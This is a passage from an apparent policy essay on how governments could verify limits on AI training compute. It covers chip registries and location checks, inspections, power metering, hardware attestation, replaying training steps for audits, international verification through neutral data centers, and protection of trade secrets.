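To cover chips that nobody rents out, a regulator has to know where they are. One way is a registry that gives every advanced AI chip an ID and records where it goes, from the factory to a data center to the scrapyard. So few factories make the best AI chips that officials could record nearly all new ones as they left the production line, which would be impossible for most electronic parts.

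The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to the companies that own them, but located the data centers of only about 3 million (15 percent). It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to sales records and building permits could certainly find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement that would fail first if dangerous models came to need less compute.

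Satellites can reliably identify data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilization, a 10-megawatt site would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about three to reach 10^24. Inspectors could therefore enforce a cap near the size of today's largest training runs with far more confidence than the very low caps in the strictest draft treaties.

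A server can remotely check the location of a chip that is on record. It sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, although governments don't use it yet. It shows which country a chip is in, but not what the chip is doing.

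Physical inspections show more and need no new technology. Inspectors compare the serial numbers in a data center with the owner's records and check that the machines work. They can also ask to see paperwork and talk to staff. The main cost is labor, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve inspections for high-risk cases. The American export-control bureau, which would do much of this work, is already short of money and modern technology, and extra funding of the kind now requested from Congress wouldn't fully solve that.

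Inspectors also need good records to compare with what they find. A few approved foreign data centers must keep inventories of their American chips and report on them twice a year, but the general export rules don't require this. Even a visit is not conclusive. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the alleged scheme included deceiving inspectors.

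Electricity meters are a cruder form of inspection. Training a large model uses a lot of power at a steady rate for weeks. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But weather simulations can look similar on a meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) proposes a formula for the most undeclared computation that a given power record could conceal, but leaves open how tight a limit such measurements can set.

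### Meters and signatures in the hardware

A more direct approach is to have the chip count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and they are not secure enough for a regulator to rely on if the chip's owner is uncooperative.

Engineers could build a secure meter into future chips, though nobody has yet built a working prototype. In one design that Ansari describes, each small security circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100, so the extra silicon would be cheap. The main drawback is the delay. Development would take between 18 months and 4 years, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chip makers began in January 2027, the meters would be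 widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Attestation is closer to being ready. A chip that supports it uses a secret key, installed at the factory, to sign a statement of which software the chip is running. Anyone can check the signature, much as a web browser checks that a bank's site is genuine. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold or left out a forbidden data set, without revealing the model. The regulator would then be relying more on the chip maker than on the developer.

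The H100 has a version of this feature, which companies use to protect confidential data. In the research Ansari reviewed in April 2026, it didn't yet work across groups of chips, although Nvidia had suggested a later generation would support this. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once. For now, attestation suits small, well-defined tasks, such as confirming that a safety test ran on a single chip and gave a particular result.

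Equipment outside the chip might provide some of the same checks sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that monitors all the data entering and leaving a data center but stores only a hash of it, along with the time. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single character of the data changes, and nobody can turn it back into the original. If inspectors later question what the data center was doing in March, the operator has to show that the jobs it declared account for all of March's traffic, which it couldn't do if an undeclared job had produced some of it.

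This would make it possible to check whether a company's list of jobs is complete, which no meter on a single chip can do. Someone would still have to check what each job did to determine whether it was legal.

### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can check a developer's description of a training run most convincingly by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, records the training data in the order it was used, and gives the auditor hashes of both so that the auditor can detect any later changes. The auditor picks a few stretches of the run at random, repeats the training steps from the saved parameters, and checks whether the results match the next saved version. A match is strong evidence that the developer used the data and method it declared.

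The results won't match exactly, because computers round off numbers as they go, and two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts differences within a set tolerance. Its checks run inside a protected part of the hardware to keep the developer's model secret, and different machines can check different stretches at the same time.

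*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a small test of the idea. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and saved its state every five steps. They had planted three violations: false figures for the model's error and for how much the parameters had changed, and a step in which the parameters weren't updated at all. The auditing program checked seven steps without finding a problem and then rejected step 35, where the recorded change in the parameters was zero but the recomputed change was about 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, or 40 percent as long. At that proportion, auditing a frontier model would be far too expensive, but the proportion should fall in longer runs.

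The reason is that the number of steps an auditor needs to check doesn't depend on the length of the run. If a fraction f of the steps are false, the chance of finding at least one by checking k random steps is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the steps are false, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding one, whether the run had 10,000 steps or a million. If the developer saves a copy of the model every 100 steps, the auditor has to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach the one it wants to check. For a run of a million steps and 10^26 FLOP, 300 checks would take about 1.5 percent of the original computation, or some six weeks on 1,000 chips. A violation that affected fewer steps would take more checks to find.

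That is affordable for a company that has just spent over $100 million on a training run, but nobody has shown that it works at close to this scale. Ansari lists proof of training among the methods that still need research. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to repeat than the fine-tuning in *ReplayAudit*, because the model produces much of its own training data by acting in simulated environments, and small differences in its actions can add up.

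A trusted platform could also do the training itself. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype in which an engineer submits a model, a data set and the training settings. The platform trains the model and produces a signed list of what went into it, which anyone can later compare with the finished files. So far it handles only fairly simple models that classify images or make predictions from tables. The signature proves that nobody altered the list, but someone would still have to examine the data set to determine whether it complied with the law.

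### Checks between rival countries

A domestic regulator can order a company to produce documents, protect employees who report violations and take executives to court. Inspectors from a foreign government, such as Americans in China or Chinese inspectors in California, could do none of this.

Harack, Trager and colleagues found in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries can't yet verify rules on what happens inside data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. Countries can already verify agreements to pool resources in a shared project. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify, because armies won't let rivals examine the weapons closely.

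The main difficulty is that the information a country reveals to show that it is complying may also help its rivals. Harack and colleagues' main answer is a neutral data center that both sides build, inspect and guard together. Each country's ordinary data centers would record hashes of the code, data and parameters they used. The country would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the hashes and run the other side's tests on them, and only the result would leave the building. The United States could check that a Chinese training run had stayed within the limit without learning how China had trained the model.

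Harack and colleagues say the hashes could be produced either by the protected computing features that some AI chips already have or by new devices on the data center's network, similar to the one that records traffic. They are doubtful about adding new security features to the chips. That would take years, and a foreign government could never be sure that the new circuits had no hidden purpose, because nobody can fully examine a modern chip without destroying it. A network device can be much simpler, so both sides could manufacture it together in an older factory. They think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, though they say the cost and difficulty of using them at a large scale are unknown.

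Ansari's study is more pessimistic in tone. It rates 20 methods and finds that those available now, such as cloud records, power readings and inspections, mostly suit a government supervising its own companies. The methods a treaty would need most, such as secure meters and proof of training, are the least developed. By the time they are ready, chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make these methods harder to introduce.

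The two studies disagree less than this suggests, since both find that nobody can verify a treaty on AI training today. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful mainly because they rely on neutral sites and network devices instead of new chips, and because they assume governments will make a serious effort. Their conclusions also rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology, including rapid progress in training methods. Aaron Scher worked on both their report and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the report isn't a wholly independent assessment of whether such a treaty could work.

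Under the draft treaty, inspectors would stay at declared data centers and continuously monitor total chip use, and a technical body would coordinate reruns of declared jobs. Scher and colleagues compare this combination to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of supplementing visits to nuclear plants with round-the-clock surveillance equipment. Ansari also takes the agency as a model. Its seals and cameras don't have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell afterward that someone has tampered with them.

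Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This is simpler than the other checks, and inspectors can do it with great confidence and without learning any secrets. But countries would also have to stop running existing models on those chips, which most draft treaties are designed to avoid.

### Training spread over many sites

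Most of these methods are easier to use if a large training run happens in one place. Developers have traditionally had to train that way because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, but newer training techniques need less communication. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold, so these techniques are still far from producing a frontier model. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that distributed training will eventually work almost as well as training in one place, and they want verification to cover small data centers too.

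How much this matters depends on the law. Under SB 53 and the AI Act, a model's total training compute counts wherever the chips are, so spreading the work out doesn't change a developer's duties. It may not hide a large company's work well either, because the company's accounts cover all its sites. A treaty that exempts small clusters is easier to evade this way. Barnett suggests several responses, such as lowering the size at which monitoring begins, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking intelligence agencies to look for hidden projects. All of them mean watching more people, most of whom will be doing nothing wrong.

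Limits on research would be even harder to verify. Barnett thinks a secret program might have trouble recruiting top people without anyone noticing. But if a country refuses to open its classified research to inspection, its rivals can't tell whether it is complying, even if it is.

### Trade secrets

The more detail of a model's design a rule covers, the more damage a careless inspector can do. A rival that knows how many chips a company has can estimate roughly how large a model the company could train, but with the company's architecture or training code, it could learn how to build a better one. A leak during an inspection would hurt the company and might also speed up the spread of the methods that the law was meant to control.

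Other regulators routinely handle valuable secrets. Officials who approve medicines see confidential details of how companies make them, and bank examiners read private loan files. AI regulators could use similar confidentiality rules, and they could often ask for less information. To enforce a limit on opaque serial depth, for example, a regulator might need only the final figure, reported by an outside expert who had examined the design.

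Regulators also don't need to use the most intrusive method on every company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layers of checks for chip exports, with cheap remote monitoring first and site visits when something looks wrong. The same approach would suit a compute threshold. A company's report, cloud bills and electricity use should roughly agree, and only a company whose figures conflicted would have to show an inspector its training code. A rule on architecture or training methods has no comparably cheap first layer, because a company's chip count and power bill, even when reported honestly, look much the same whether or not it follows the rule.
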